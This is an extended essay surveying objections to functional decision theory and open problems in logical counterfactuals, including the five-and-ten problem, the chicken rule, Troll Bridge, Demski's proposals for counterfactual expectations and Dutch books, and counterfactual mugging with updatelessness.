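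This answers the calculator example well, since FDT only requires the two outputs to vary together. It works less well against MacAskill's further worry that too many relabellings are possible. On most accounts of physical computation, a process runs an algorithm if its physical states map onto the algorithm's states. Many such mappings are available, so a single process can count as running many algorithms at once. MacAskill imagines that some process in the US economy happens to match the agent's algorithm. An FDT agent deciding how many boxes to take would then have to imagine the economy changing with its choice.

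Demski agrees that a successful theory must avoid this result, and he calls it one of the main obstacles. He thinks philosophers have other reasons to need facts about which computations are running, such as deciding whether an organism is suffering. That makes a definition worth looking for without supplying one.

He also suggests treating logical counterfactuals as subjective, much as Bayesians treat probabilities. That fits the view that counterfactuals belong to an agent's model, and it removes the need for an objective fact about the calculators. But it makes FDT's advice less definite, because two agents could agree about every physical detail of a predictor, draw different graphs and choose different numbers of boxes, and FDT has no rule for saying that either is mistaken. Demski himself says that adding to the indeterminacy Bayesians already accept is a drawback.

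### Predictors who use rough methods

A predictor can predict the agent's choice without running anything like the agent's algorithm. MacAskill suggests that the predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. She might look at how the agent has behaved before. Or she might paint the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favorite color and that the agent will find the box hard to leave behind. A Newcomb problem can be built around any predictor who does better than chance.

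On the most natural reading, FDT treats these predictions as merely correlated with the agent's decision, so the agent takes both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the reason for adopting FDT, since the intuition in favor of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. Defenders could reply that the predictions subjunctively depend on the agent's decision, but no one can check this without an account of subjunctive dependence. Until there is one, he says, FDT is more "a promissory note" than a new decision theory.

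Most defenders would take both boxes when the predictor looks only at nationality. A MIRI employee who commented on the post says the agent should ask whether the predictor is using features that the agent's decision controls. Nationality is not such a feature, since deciding to one-box doesn't make an agent Scottish. The commenter adds that the difficulty is entirely in translating the English description of a problem into the graph.

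Demski's version of the example shows how hard that can be. Suppose the agent is a Scot who two-boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10 per cent of Scots read as children. If the agent had one-boxed, perhaps those other readers would have too. That would change the predictor's figures for Scots, though maybe not enough to change her prediction. Drawing this graph requires deciding how much of the other readers' reasoning resembles the agent's, and whether supposing a different output for the agent changes theirs, which neither the example nor FDT specifies.

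MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. Suppose some physical condition makes people likely to one-box and also causes money to be put in box B. FDT recommends two-boxing, because the choice and the money are only correlated. But if another agent checks for the condition and puts the money in the box, and she is sophisticated enough to count as a predictor, FDT recommends one-boxing. A simple mechanism could be turned into a full predictor through a long series of small changes, and FDT's recommendation must flip at one of them.

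His critics reply that any theory that tells people to pick the best option will produce sudden changes. Someone choosing the cheaper of two hotels will switch as soon as a gradual price rise makes the other one cheaper. This shows that sudden changes are not a flaw in themselves. But anyone can look up the hotels' prices and calculate where the switch will happen. In the series of predictors, the prediction gradually depends more on the agent's function, and nobody knows how to measure that dependence.

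### A twin who copies the agent some of the time

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows what such a measure would have to provide. The payoffs are as before: $1,000,000 each for mutual cooperation, $1,000 each for mutual defection, and $1,001,000 for a lone defector, who leaves the other player with nothing. Suppose that the other player copies the agent's choice with probability p, and otherwise cooperates with a fixed probability q, whatever the agent does. In dollars, the expected values are

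EU(cooperate) = p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × q × 1,000,000

EU(defect) = 1,000 + (1 − p) × q × 1,000,000

Defecting always earns an extra $1,000, but cooperating earns $1,000,000 whenever the other player copies it. The expected gain from cooperating instead of defecting is p × $1,000,000 − $1,000 for any value of q, so cooperating earns more on average if p is greater than 0.001.

The threshold becomes 0.5005 if the other player does the opposite whenever they don't copy the agent, because cooperating is then worth p × 1,000,000 and defecting is worth p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000. In this version, p = 0.5 means that the other player's choice is unrelated to the agent's, so a very weak dependence is still enough to make cooperation the better choice, as in the previous version.

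FDT can use p once the agent has it, but it includes no method for finding p. Records of past games aren't enough to determine it. Suppose that in past games each player cooperated half the time and the two choices matched in 82 per cent of games. One explanation is that the other player ran the agent's program with probability 0.64 and tossed a coin the rest of the time. In that case p is 0.64, and cooperating is better by $639,000. Another explanation is that something in the players' childhoods fixed both choices in 64 per cent of games, and each player tossed a coin in the rest. If the childhood influence is like the lesion, p is zero, and defecting is better by $1,000.

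The records would be the same in both cases. It is also unclear whether a shared childhood is like a lesion. If it taught the players to reason about the dilemma in the same way, it might have made them partial copies of each other. Two siblings could share most of their reasoning about money but disagree about whether to trust people, and FDT doesn't determine whether p would then be 0.1 or 0.7.

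Supporters of FDT disagree about this even in one of their standard examples. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) argues that FDT agents pay and therefore survive, since even an ordinary driver can learn something about what rules a passenger follows. A reader commented that a human driver responds to things like facial expressions and doesn't run anything close to the passenger's algorithm, so FDT as written doesn't recommend paying. He thought many of the interesting problems depend on "the spirit of FDT", which nobody has formalized well.

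One response is that people manage without a definition. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans have some ability to notice when others are predicting them and to take this into account, which suggests workable heuristics exist. Physicists and doctors also use many concepts they can't define exactly. In the twin dilemma above, the agent needs only a rough judgement, because almost any resemblance will put p above 0.001.

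But the threshold is so low only because the reward for mutual cooperation is so large. If that reward were $2,000 instead of $1,000,000, and a lone defector got $3,000, cooperation would pay only if p were above 0.5. The agent would then have to know whether the other player's reasoning depends on its own to degree 0.4 or 0.6. Intuition is reliable for exact copies and complete strangers, but not for distinctions this fine.

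### Using correlation instead

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, explains why ordinary conditional probabilities can't replace a measure of similarity. The essay repeats MacAskill's objections and claims that FDT gives no advice even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. That reading of Yudkowsky and Soares goes too far, because they say explicitly that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it. The more useful part of the essay examines two possible replacements for the missing measure.

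In the simplest replacement, the agent asks how much money it would expect to have if it learned that its algorithm outputs one-boxing, and how much if it learned that the output is two-boxing. These questions usually have definite answers. But suppose that a gene makes people likely to two-box, and that the predictor looks only for the gene. If the agent learned that its algorithm one-boxes, it would conclude that it probably lacks the gene and that box B is probably full. It would therefore take one box, although the gene doesn't depend on its decision. By the same reasoning, it would give up smoking in the lesion problem. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that this version of FDT is just an updateless form of EDT, with the flaw that FDT was supposed to fix.

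Under a narrower rule, the agent would consider only what it expects other algorithms to output. A lesion is not an algorithm, so the rule again permits smoking. But suppose an algorithm scans people for the lesion and, if it finds one, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. The harm now comes from an algorithm's output, and that output is correlated with the agent's. The rule therefore forbids smoking, even though smoking still has no effect on the agent's health.

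FDT therefore needs a measure of similarity that isn't just the correlation between outputs and that ignores irrelevant resemblances, such as whether two people make the same kinds of jokes. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that such a measure exists. The two failures give that doubt some support, but they don't prove it right.

An agent can sometimes establish dependence without using correlation. Suppose twin programs are written in languages that are identical except that upper-case and lower-case letters are swapped. One program can prove that translating code between the languages never changes what the code does, so if it supposes that its own code outputs "cooperate", it can infer that its twin cooperates too. It couldn't prove anything similar about a gene. This method doesn't help with the siblings or the driver, though, because no exact translation connects their reasoning.

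The essay also describes a paradox in which someone who has been psychologically identical to the agent until now defects against it in a prisoner's dilemma. If the agent defects too, they seem to be running the same algorithm, and FDT recommends cooperating with a copy. But if the agent cooperates, their algorithms must differ, and then it should have defected. As with the predictor's copy in Newcomb's problem, a reasoner can hold fixed either the other player's output or the match between the two players' outputs. The paradox comes from switching between these assumptions partway through the reasoning. FDT's supporters would hold the match fixed, but they still need a rule for determining when a match exists.

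### A pragmatic version of FDT

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply to the essay, agrees with the critics about FDT as its inventors stated it. It proposes a replacement that uses neither logical counterfactuals nor a general definition of "the same algorithm". The agent first works out what CDT recommends, then looks for processes that are probably isomorphic to its own decision process. For each one, it calculates the best choice assuming the other process will make the matching choice, and weights the result by the probability that the two are isomorphic. If nothing it finds beats CDT's recommendation, it follows CDT.

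A partial isomorphism can be enough. Two negotiators from the same culture might share only their response to a very low offer, which is sufficient if that response is all the agent needs to predict. The agent can look for matches by comparing code, by testing both processes on many inputs, or by checking a predictor's record in randomized trials. It ignores any match that it can't use to gain something. It therefore ignores the US economy, since nobody has identified an isomorphism there that an agent could exploit.

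The proposal gives clear advice for several kinds of predictor. The agent takes both boxes if the predictor looks only at the agent's nationality, and usually also if the predictor is a shrewd person relying on instinct. It takes one box if the predictor runs a full simulation of it. An agent that can tell whether it is in the simulation would take one box there and both boxes in reality.

This theory is more usable and probably close to what a sensible person would do. It is still not a specification, because the agent relies on general good judgement to identify isomorphisms. *Pragmatic FDT* accepts that agents with different abilities to find isomorphisms will make different choices.

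Allowing partial matches also brings back some of MacAskill's problem. The fewer inputs two processes have to agree on, the easier it is to find a match. If only one input matters, any process that produces an output matches any other under some relabelling. To rule out accidental matches, the agent needs to know what the other process would have done if the agent had chosen differently.

*Pragmatic FDT* rejects the gene as a match because nobody has seen a gene change with a person's decision. But in a single game, nobody sees a prediction change with the decision either. Changing the agent's program would distinguish a predictor who runs simulations from one who looks at genes, but only if the change came before the prediction. *Pragmatic FDT* therefore still needs a reason to imagine changing the program before the prediction rather than after it.

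## Computing the consequences of an action the agent will not take

An agent without a graph could try to work out the consequences of its options by logic alone. If it has the source code of its environment, including the part that runs the agent itself, then "if I do a, I get u" is a precise claim about what two programs output, and the agent can look for a proof of it. The agent can work out from the code which processes depend on its decision, without being told. But logic also yields proofs about actions the agent won't take, and many of these are useless for deciding what to do.

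### The five-and-ten problem

The simplest example is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The environment is a program that pays the agent the amount it takes. The agent looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe how programs run. It takes the $5 if PA proves a sentence of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

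This rule can fail even though the correct values are x = 5 and y = 10. The conditionals in these sentences are material, so if the agent takes the $5, "if I take $10, I get nothing" is true simply because the agent doesn't take the $10. So if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, it also proves this conditional.

Löb's theorem shows how such a proof is possible even though the agent takes the $5 only if it already has a proof in favor of doing so. The theorem says that if PA proves "if PA proves S, then S is true" for some sentence S, then PA also proves S. So PA, if consistent, can't prove that conditional for every S, because if it proved "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would prove 0 = 1. This implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Schwarz applies the same reasoning to a mechanical mind whose beliefs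 are consistent with PA and could be listed by a computer. Such a mind cannot believe that its own beliefs never lead to 0 = 1.

Now let S be the sentence "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves S.
2. S gives a higher payoff for taking the $5 than for taking the $10, so the agent's rule makes it take the $5.
3. The environment pays $5 to an agent that takes the $5, so the first half of S is true.
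4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of S is true because its "if" part is false.
5. Therefore, if PA proves S, then S is true.
6. PA can carry out steps 1 to 5 itself, so by Löb's theorem PA proves S.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Researchers call such proofs spurious, although they contain no false step. The agent does take the $5, so both halves of S are true. But the conditional that leads the agent to turn down the $10 is true only because the agent turns it down.

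### Acting against a proof of one's own action

The usual fix is the "chicken rule", which the post *Troll Bridge* describes in several versions. In the simplest version, if an agent proves that it won't take an action, it immediately takes that action.

This blocks the spurious proof. PA can easily prove from the environment's code that taking the $10 pays $10. If PA also proved S, which implies that taking the $10 pays nothing, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the $10, so step 2 of the argument fails. If PA is consistent, the agent never acts on the rule, because a proof that it won't take an action would make it take that action, contradicting the proof.

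Agents that use probabilities need a similar rule. They can take any action they assign probability zero, take any action whose probability falls below a small threshold, or occasionally choose an action at random. The last method, called exploration, also gives the agent experience of every option.

Under all of these approaches, the agent can never be sure what it will do, even when the choice is obvious, and its rule commits it to terrible actions in some circumstances. With random exploration, those circumstances eventually arise. Abram Demski points out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that an agent that explores randomly would sooner or later press a button that destroys the world.

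Forced uncertainty can also produce bad estimates. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior action and will take the best one only if a cosmic ray disrupts its hardware. If it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset. The calculation is well defined because the best action has a nonzero probability, but it makes that action look bad by including the cost of damage the action would not cause.

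### Two attempts to formalize updateless decision theory

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein tried a graph, similar to the one FDT uses, and a proof search. The graph was difficult to draw, and they had no rule for working out how other algorithms' outputs change when one algorithm's output does. If the agent's output changes, a program that copies the agent 80 per cent of the time is clearly affected. It is less clear what happens to a program that tends to match the agent without ever referring to it, or to one that relies on an imperfect model of the agent. A rule would have to define how one mathematical fact can "affect" another.

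The proof search does not use the graph and instead takes the code of the environment and the agent as input. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome it checks each possible action to see whether Peano arithmetic proves that the action leads to that outcome. It returns the first action for which there is such a proof, or the alphabetically first action if no such proof exists for any outcome.

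Consider a prisoner's dilemma against an identical program, with payoffs of 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The algorithm first looks for a proof that one of its actions yields 3, and finds none because the two programs always act alike. It then looks for a proof of 2, finds that cooperating yields it, and cooperates. The algorithm needs no separate step to locate its twin or recognize the twin's code, because the proof search does this.

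No computer could run this algorithm, because it has to know whether an infinite search would find a proof. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best action, not a practical method. They worry more about what happens when the algorithm evaluates another agent. Suppose an agent can choose High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and its program always returns Low. PA proves that this agent doesn't choose Med, so it also proves "if the agent chooses Med, the outcome is 3". If the algorithm checks Med before High, it names Med as the agent's best action.

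Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed that the algorithm does better when it evaluates itself. If PA proved that the algorithm doesn't take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome on the list. Since the algorithm checks the best outcome first, it would have to return either that action, which would contradict the proof, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. So either the algorithm gets the best outcome or PA can't rule out any of its actions, in which case the proofs it finds are genuine. The search order serves the same purpose as a chicken rule. In the five-and-ten problem, the algorithm takes the $10 because it looks for a way to get $10 before it considers anything worse.

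This protection only helps with outcomes that PA can prove. If the environment involves chance, or contains other agents searching for proofs about the algorithm, there may be no proof for any option. The natural extension is to calculate expected utility conditional on each action, but this is again undefined for actions with probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic an algorithm would break by returning something other than its real output, and how that would affect other algorithms. They allow that these questions may not be meaningful, and that there may be no satisfactory general method for answering them.

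### Troll Bridge

In the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof is about an action the agent's own rule makes it avoid, and the chicken rule prevents that proof. Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which the chicken rule itself causes the trouble.

An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth +10, or stay on its side, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if and only if the agent crosses for a bad reason. *Troll Bridge* begins with a purely logical version, in which the bad reason is that PA, the agent's own logic, is inconsistent. An inconsistent logic proves everything, including that crossing is a good idea. The agent takes whichever action has the highest payoff it can prove, and by default it stays. The argument against crossing is this:

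1. Suppose that PA proves that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. According to its program, the agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing leads to +10 or to 0.
4. PA has then proved two different payoffs for an action that the agent really takes, so PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. Therefore, if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
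7. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing leads to −10.

The agent can also prove that staying is worth 0, so it stays. That is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because it can't prove that its logic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But its reason for staying is strange. It is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, when it ought to be unsure, and it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

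Probabilities might help, since an agent that thinks its logic is very probably sound could accept a small risk. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1 to whatever its logic proves and 0 to whatever its logic refutes. It follows a chicken rule, so it crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing and stays if it assigns probability 0 to staying. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff and stays if there is a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

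Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing, which is worse than staying, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, again, such a proof exists, so the agent expects −10 from crossing and stays.

The agent's prior does not affect this argument. If the agent had assigned a 1 per cent chance to crossing for a bad reason, an ordinary expected-value calculation would have valued crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. It stays anyway, and it would stay even if the explosion's payoff were −0.000001 instead of −10, because it is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion.

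Experience doesn't protect the agent either. *Troll Bridge* describes a version for agents that learn by logical induction, in which the troll also punishes random exploration. The agent might cross safely many times, collecting +10 each time, then find the proof and never cross again. A simple reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards without logical reasoning, doesn't have this problem. If it starts out confident that crossing is good, it crosses and keeps being rewarded.

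One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because the agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing is a good idea. That amounts to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent logic can do. The reply in the comments compares this to evaluating a chess move. If a player assumes she would make the move only if she had gone mad, she will expect to play the rest of the game badly, and so will reject the move. But the move looks mad only because she has rejected it. She needs to work out its consequences before deciding whether making it would be mad.

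The same post compares the problem to the smoking lesion. An EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of a lesion, and an agent at the bridge refuses to cross because crossing would be evidence of a fault in its logic. Both add the action to what they know and infer what follows, as if they had observed themselves taking it. This reasoning seems to need the chicken rule to rule out spurious proofs, and the chicken rule makes it fail at the bridge.

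### Counterfactuals as subjective as probabilities

Demski's response, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, is that a theory should allow a wide range of counterfactual beliefs and look for the few constraints that separate rational ones from irrational ones, instead of looking for a procedure that gives the correct counterfactuals. He credits Eisenstat with the idea and compares it to the history of probability. The laws of probability require a person's probabilities to be consistent, so that, for example, the probabilities of rain and no rain tomorrow add up to 1, but they don't determine how likely rain is. Someone who insisted on finding the objectively correct probabilities first might never have discovered those laws. Demski thinks the search for correct logical counterfactuals has misled people in the same way.

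He starts with a version that has almost no constraints, which he calls permissive CDT. The name can mislead, since Demski uses "CDT" for any theory that evaluates actions by counterfactuals, whether or not these follow physical causes. The theory takes "if B were the case, A would be", written C(A|B), as a basic notion that it doesn't define in terms of anything else. Its one firm axiom is

C(A|B) & B → A

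If B is true, then whatever would hold if B were true does hold. An agent can therefore test a counterfactual about an action by taking that action. Any further axioms must be weak enough that an agent can rationally take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent follows no chicken rule and is not forced to explore. It takes the action that looks best, and it experiments only when it expects the value of what it learns to outweigh any loss from experimenting.

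Such an agent can cross the troll's bridge. Even if it proves "if I cross, I get −10", it can still believe that it would get +10 if it crossed, because the axioms don't require counterfactuals to follow material conditionals. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent stays, so the argument that uses Löb's theorem to show it won't cross fails.

Demski nevertheless rejects permissive CDT because he thinks it permits too much. The opposing view, which he calls the inferential theory, is that an agent should treat a possible action exactly like new information. A Bayesian agent would update on the action, and a proof-based agent would add it to its axioms. This is the intuition behind EDT, and it gives the wrong result at the bridge. Demski looks for a position between the two views, whereas counterfactual nonrealism, as he reads it, conflates them.

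### A Dutch book against diverging expectations

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. Demski argues that a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectation for an action differs from its conditional expectation, provided the agent gives the action positive probability.

Demski's small version of Newcomb's problem can illustrate the bets. One box holds $1, and the other holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to one-box. Suppose the agent judges actions by what they physically cause and gives itself a 10 per cent chance of one-boxing. Its conditional expectation for one-boxing is $10, but its counterfactual expectation is $1, because it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the $10 is there whatever it does.

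Before the agent decides, a bookmaker offers it a contract that pays whatever the agent gets from the boxes, minus $1, if it one-boxes, and nothing if it two-boxes. The agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will receive $9, so it values the contract at $0.90 and pays $0.20 for it.

While the agent is deciding, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $0.10. The agent evaluates the offer using its counterfactual expectations. If it were to one-box, it would expect $1 from the boxes, and the contract would pay nothing on average. If it were to two-box, the contract would certainly pay nothing. Selling looks $0.10 better in both cases, so the agent sells. It has then lost $0.10 whatever it does with the boxes, and the bookmaker needed no information that the agent lacked.

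Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make a related argument in a philosophy journal article, *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. They describe a scenario in which a CDT agent makes a single choice that loses money on average, then extend it to a Dutch book that plays out over time. The idea that CDT agents can be exploited this way is therefore not unique to Demski's proposal.

MIRI's newsletter singled out Alex Mennen's critique of Demski's argument. Mennen asked why an agent that follows a deterministic theory should give more than one action a positive probability. The answer affects whether the bets work. Suppose the agent intends to two-box but has a built-in 10 per cent chance of one-boxing at random. It will sell the contract as part of its intended action, but the contract gets its value from the random cases, in which the agent didn't choose to sell. If it can still decide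 whether to sell when its intended action fails, it will keep the contract, because its estimate for deliberately one-boxing doesn't apply to one-boxing by accident. In either case, the agent is not guaranteed to lose.

Mennen also considered an agent that is uncertain because it expects to learn something before it acts. By the time it acts, it will know what it is going to do, and its expectations will have changed. If the contract refers to its old expectations, the agent may no longer want to sell. If the contract refers to its new ones, the agent won't buy, because it will see that the contract pays off only if it takes an action it then considers inferior.

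Demski replied that the argument applies only to actions that still have positive probability just before the agent decides. He thinks this is normal, since an agent with limited computing power often can't predict the result of its own calculation. He also distinguishes between an agent and the theory that advises it. An agent that sometimes acts at random might escape the loss, but CDT should give such agents good advice too, and it advises them to accept the losing bets.

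This is a fair defense of the Dutch book as a constraint on uncertain agents, but it includes the concession that the constraint barely applies to the case that first made logical counterfactuals puzzling. If a deterministic agent knows that it will one-box, the argument requires its two expectations for one-boxing to agree. Two-boxing has probability zero, so the agent may expect anything from it.

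Conditional expectations may also be the wrong ones to match. In the cosmic-ray case, the agent's conditional expectation for the best action is very low because taking that action is a sign of damage. If its counterfactual expectations had to match, the agent would reject the best action for the same poor reason. Demski relies on learning to prevent this. If an agent's two expectations for an action keep differing, it has reason to try the action and find out which is right, unless it is shortsighted or fears an irreversible disaster. He conjectures that the two would converge where experiments are safe, but accepts that they may differ forever if the agent has reason to avoid experimenting.

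### Agreement in fact but not under a supposition

Demski wants to keep the constraint and still have the agent cross the bridge. He proposes that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in the situations an agent really faces, but may differ inside a hypothetical.

Suppose an agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations are both +10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and it chooses by the counterfactual ones. No bookmaker can exploit it, because the two agree. The argument for staying begins by supposing a proof that crossing leads to −10. Under that supposition, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can remain at +10. The agent therefore still crosses, because crossing looks best. That is a good reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and the agent gets +10.

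Finding the proof would no longer make its conclusion true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and there is no such proof. The agent's conditional expectation can therefore stay at +10 too. The two expectations would have differed only in a situation that never arises.

A troll could respond by punishing any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. Demski replies that this would amount to punishing everyone who doesn't follow EDT. Since EDT agents don't cross, nobody could cross safely. The original problem is disturbing because the agent apparently could cross safely.

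A commenter on the post found a harder version of the problem. The agent's counterfactuals must come from some system of reasoning, X. If the troll blows up the bridge whenever X is inconsistent, and X is similar enough to ordinary logic, the argument for staying can be repeated inside X. Demski called this a serious concern. He replied that X can be very weak, since the subjective theory puts so few constraints on counterfactuals. But he granted that this only makes crossing permissible, and he had no version of X that would make it irrational to accept the argument for staying. The commenter added that an agent who starts out convinced that crossing is worth −10, and so never tries it, seems just as acceptable as one convinced of the opposite.

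### What the constraints would have to do

Demski stipulates that the two expectations in his example agree, but a theory would have to make them agree. He calls the theory he is looking for restrictive CDT. Its constraints should be strong enough that an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations converge as the agent learns, but weak enough that a proof about an action doesn't determine the counterfactual.

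Newcomb's problem shows why learning isn't enough without such constraints. Let P be the agent's probability of one-boxing in the version with $1 and $10, and suppose the agent faces the problem again and again. It is considering two hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Payoff if it one-boxed | Payoff if it two-boxed |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction doesn't vary with the choice | $10 × P | $1 + $10 × P |
| The prediction always matches the choice | $10 | $1 |

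If P is one half, the values in the top row are $5 and $6. If the agent then one-boxes and receives $10, that looks like evidence that the prediction matches the choice, since the expected payoff under the other hypothesis was $5.

Demski models learning by logical induction as a market in which traders bet on claims, and traders who bet well gain influence. In permissive CDT, a bet on what two-boxing would have paid stays open after the agent one-boxes. A trader who thinks the prediction was fixed reasons that the $10 was there all along, so two-boxing would have paid $11. If such traders dominate the market, the price moves to $11, and those who bet on $1 lose money. The agent never sees what two-boxing would have paid, so nothing corrects the price. Demski wasn't sure that the traders who favor a fixed prediction could do this forever, and a commenter argued that they might lose under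 other assumptions about how the market sets prices.

One remedy would be to cancel and refund bets on actions the agent doesn't take. Only predictions about the chosen action would then count, and the traders who expected the prediction to match the choice would win. But ordinary conditional bets bring back the problem with the bridge. A trader normally bets on A given B by betting on "A and B" and buying insurance against B being false. Once there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, a bet on "the agent crosses and gets +10" is worth nothing, so the conditional bet is too.

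Demski therefore needs a new kind of conditional bet, whose price doesn't automatically follow from a proof that B implies A. This means giving up the usual formula for conditional probability, P(A|B) = P(A & B) / P(B), even when P(B) isn't zero. Philosophers have questioned the formula as a definition, but Demski thinks they still accept it whenever it gives an answer, and he calls his own departure from it radical. In the comments, he suggested combining the bet and the insurance into a single contract that traders can't split, though he admitted that this "sounds like a huge hack". A trader who tried to profit from the proof would then gain only if the agent crossed.

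A researcher working on infra-Bayesianism questioned whether Demski's approach needs a market. Infra-Bayesian agents learn from hypotheses that describe only part of their environment. If one of these hypotheses is correct, the agent should eventually do at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees. The researcher asked why it should matter that traders could exploit an agent if no such trades are possible in its environment, and Demski accepted this as a weakness of his approach. The researcher also asked for a case in which an infra-Bayesian agent fails because it doesn't respect logic. Demski had none, and he thought it plausible that such agents would handle the bridge well by discarding the hypotheses that do badly there. He objected that this wouldn't explain how an agent that reasons logically should think about crossing. This objection has little force for someone who wants an agent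 that makes good decisions, but it matters more for FDT and UDT, which require the agent to reason about its own program.

Demski did not claim to have built the hybrid, writing that he had "not yet concretely constructed any way out". He offered the post partly as a list of mathematical problems for others to work on. A later commenter reported having a fairly simple theory along these lines. An agent using it was supposed to keep its counterfactuals in line with its conditional expectations, cross the bridge, cooperate with copies of itself and, depending on how the problem was set up, take one box. The commenter hadn't fully formalized the theory, and it did not cover how an agent would learn its counterfactuals or whether the agent would want its successors to use the same theory.

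Even a finished hybrid would leave some of FDT's standard cases unsolved. In the termite problem, an agent whose counterfactual expectations match its conditional ones would seem to pay on receiving the letter, as an EDT agent does. Demski assigns this kind of case, along with transparent boxes and counterfactual mugging, to a separate problem he calls logical updatelessness. In that problem, the agent chooses a policy using a prior that it has not updated on certain computed or proved facts.

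## How much learned information a policy should ignore

A UDT agent judges its policies using a prior that it hasn't updated. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this as doing whatever the agent's earlier self would have committed to. But an agent has many earlier selves. It could use the prior it had just before its latest observation, or one from before it knew any arithmetic, and the formulas for UDT1 and UDT1.1 work with either.

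### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, from Vladimir Nesov's 2009 LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging*. A predictor the agent knows to be honest says she has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so she asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, she would have given the agent $10,000, but only if she predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent hears about the game only now and will never meet her again, so it gains nothing by paying.

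Before the toss, a policy of paying on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent knows the coin landed tails, paying only loses it $100. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes that CDT and EDT agents refuse, while a UDT agent pays.

One argument for paying uses a symmetrical version of the game. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then hands over $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $9,900, and one that always refuses gets nothing. But here the paying agent is better off in the situation it is actually in, whereas in Nesov's version an agent that pays on tails loses $100, and only its counterpart after heads would have been richer.

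In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski calls cases like the symmetrical game "all-upside" and cases like Nesov's "mixed-upside". In a mixed-upside case, the claim that paying is better depends entirely on the agent's prior. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* traces the 0.5 in the calculation to the predictor's report that the coin was fair. The agent gets that report along with the news that the coin landed tails, so it has to use one thing the predictor told it and ignore the other, although it may never have known about the coin without also knowing the result.

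A commenter on Nesov's post showed how much the prior matters by inventing an opposite predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to any agent that would refuse to pay the original predictor. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting the original. A policy of paying is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so refusing is better if p is above about 0.33. A UDT agent with such a prior refuses even after meeting the original predictor, because it does not update on the fact that No-mega did not appear.

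### Replacing the coin with a digit of pi

Nesov later replaced the coin with a mathematical fact. The predictor announces that she has calculated the 10,000th decimal digit of pi and that it is 8. Because 8 is even, she asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, she would have given $10,000 to an agent that would pay the $100 if the digit were even.

Before anyone calculates a distant digit of pi, it is reasonable to think that odd and even are equally likely. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduces this kind of uncertainty with the 10^100th digit, which no computer has calculated. But the 10,000th digit is easy to calculate, and an agent that has done so knows that an odd digit was never possible. To follow the policy worth $4,950, the agent has to choose without using a fact it can compute.

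The original form of UDT doesn't need such a state because it assumes an agent with unlimited computing power. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent of this kind, Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his mind. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, but he always knows how a given game responds to a given series of button presses. He could be uncertain about the result of a coin toss, but not about a digit of pi, because he could calculate it.

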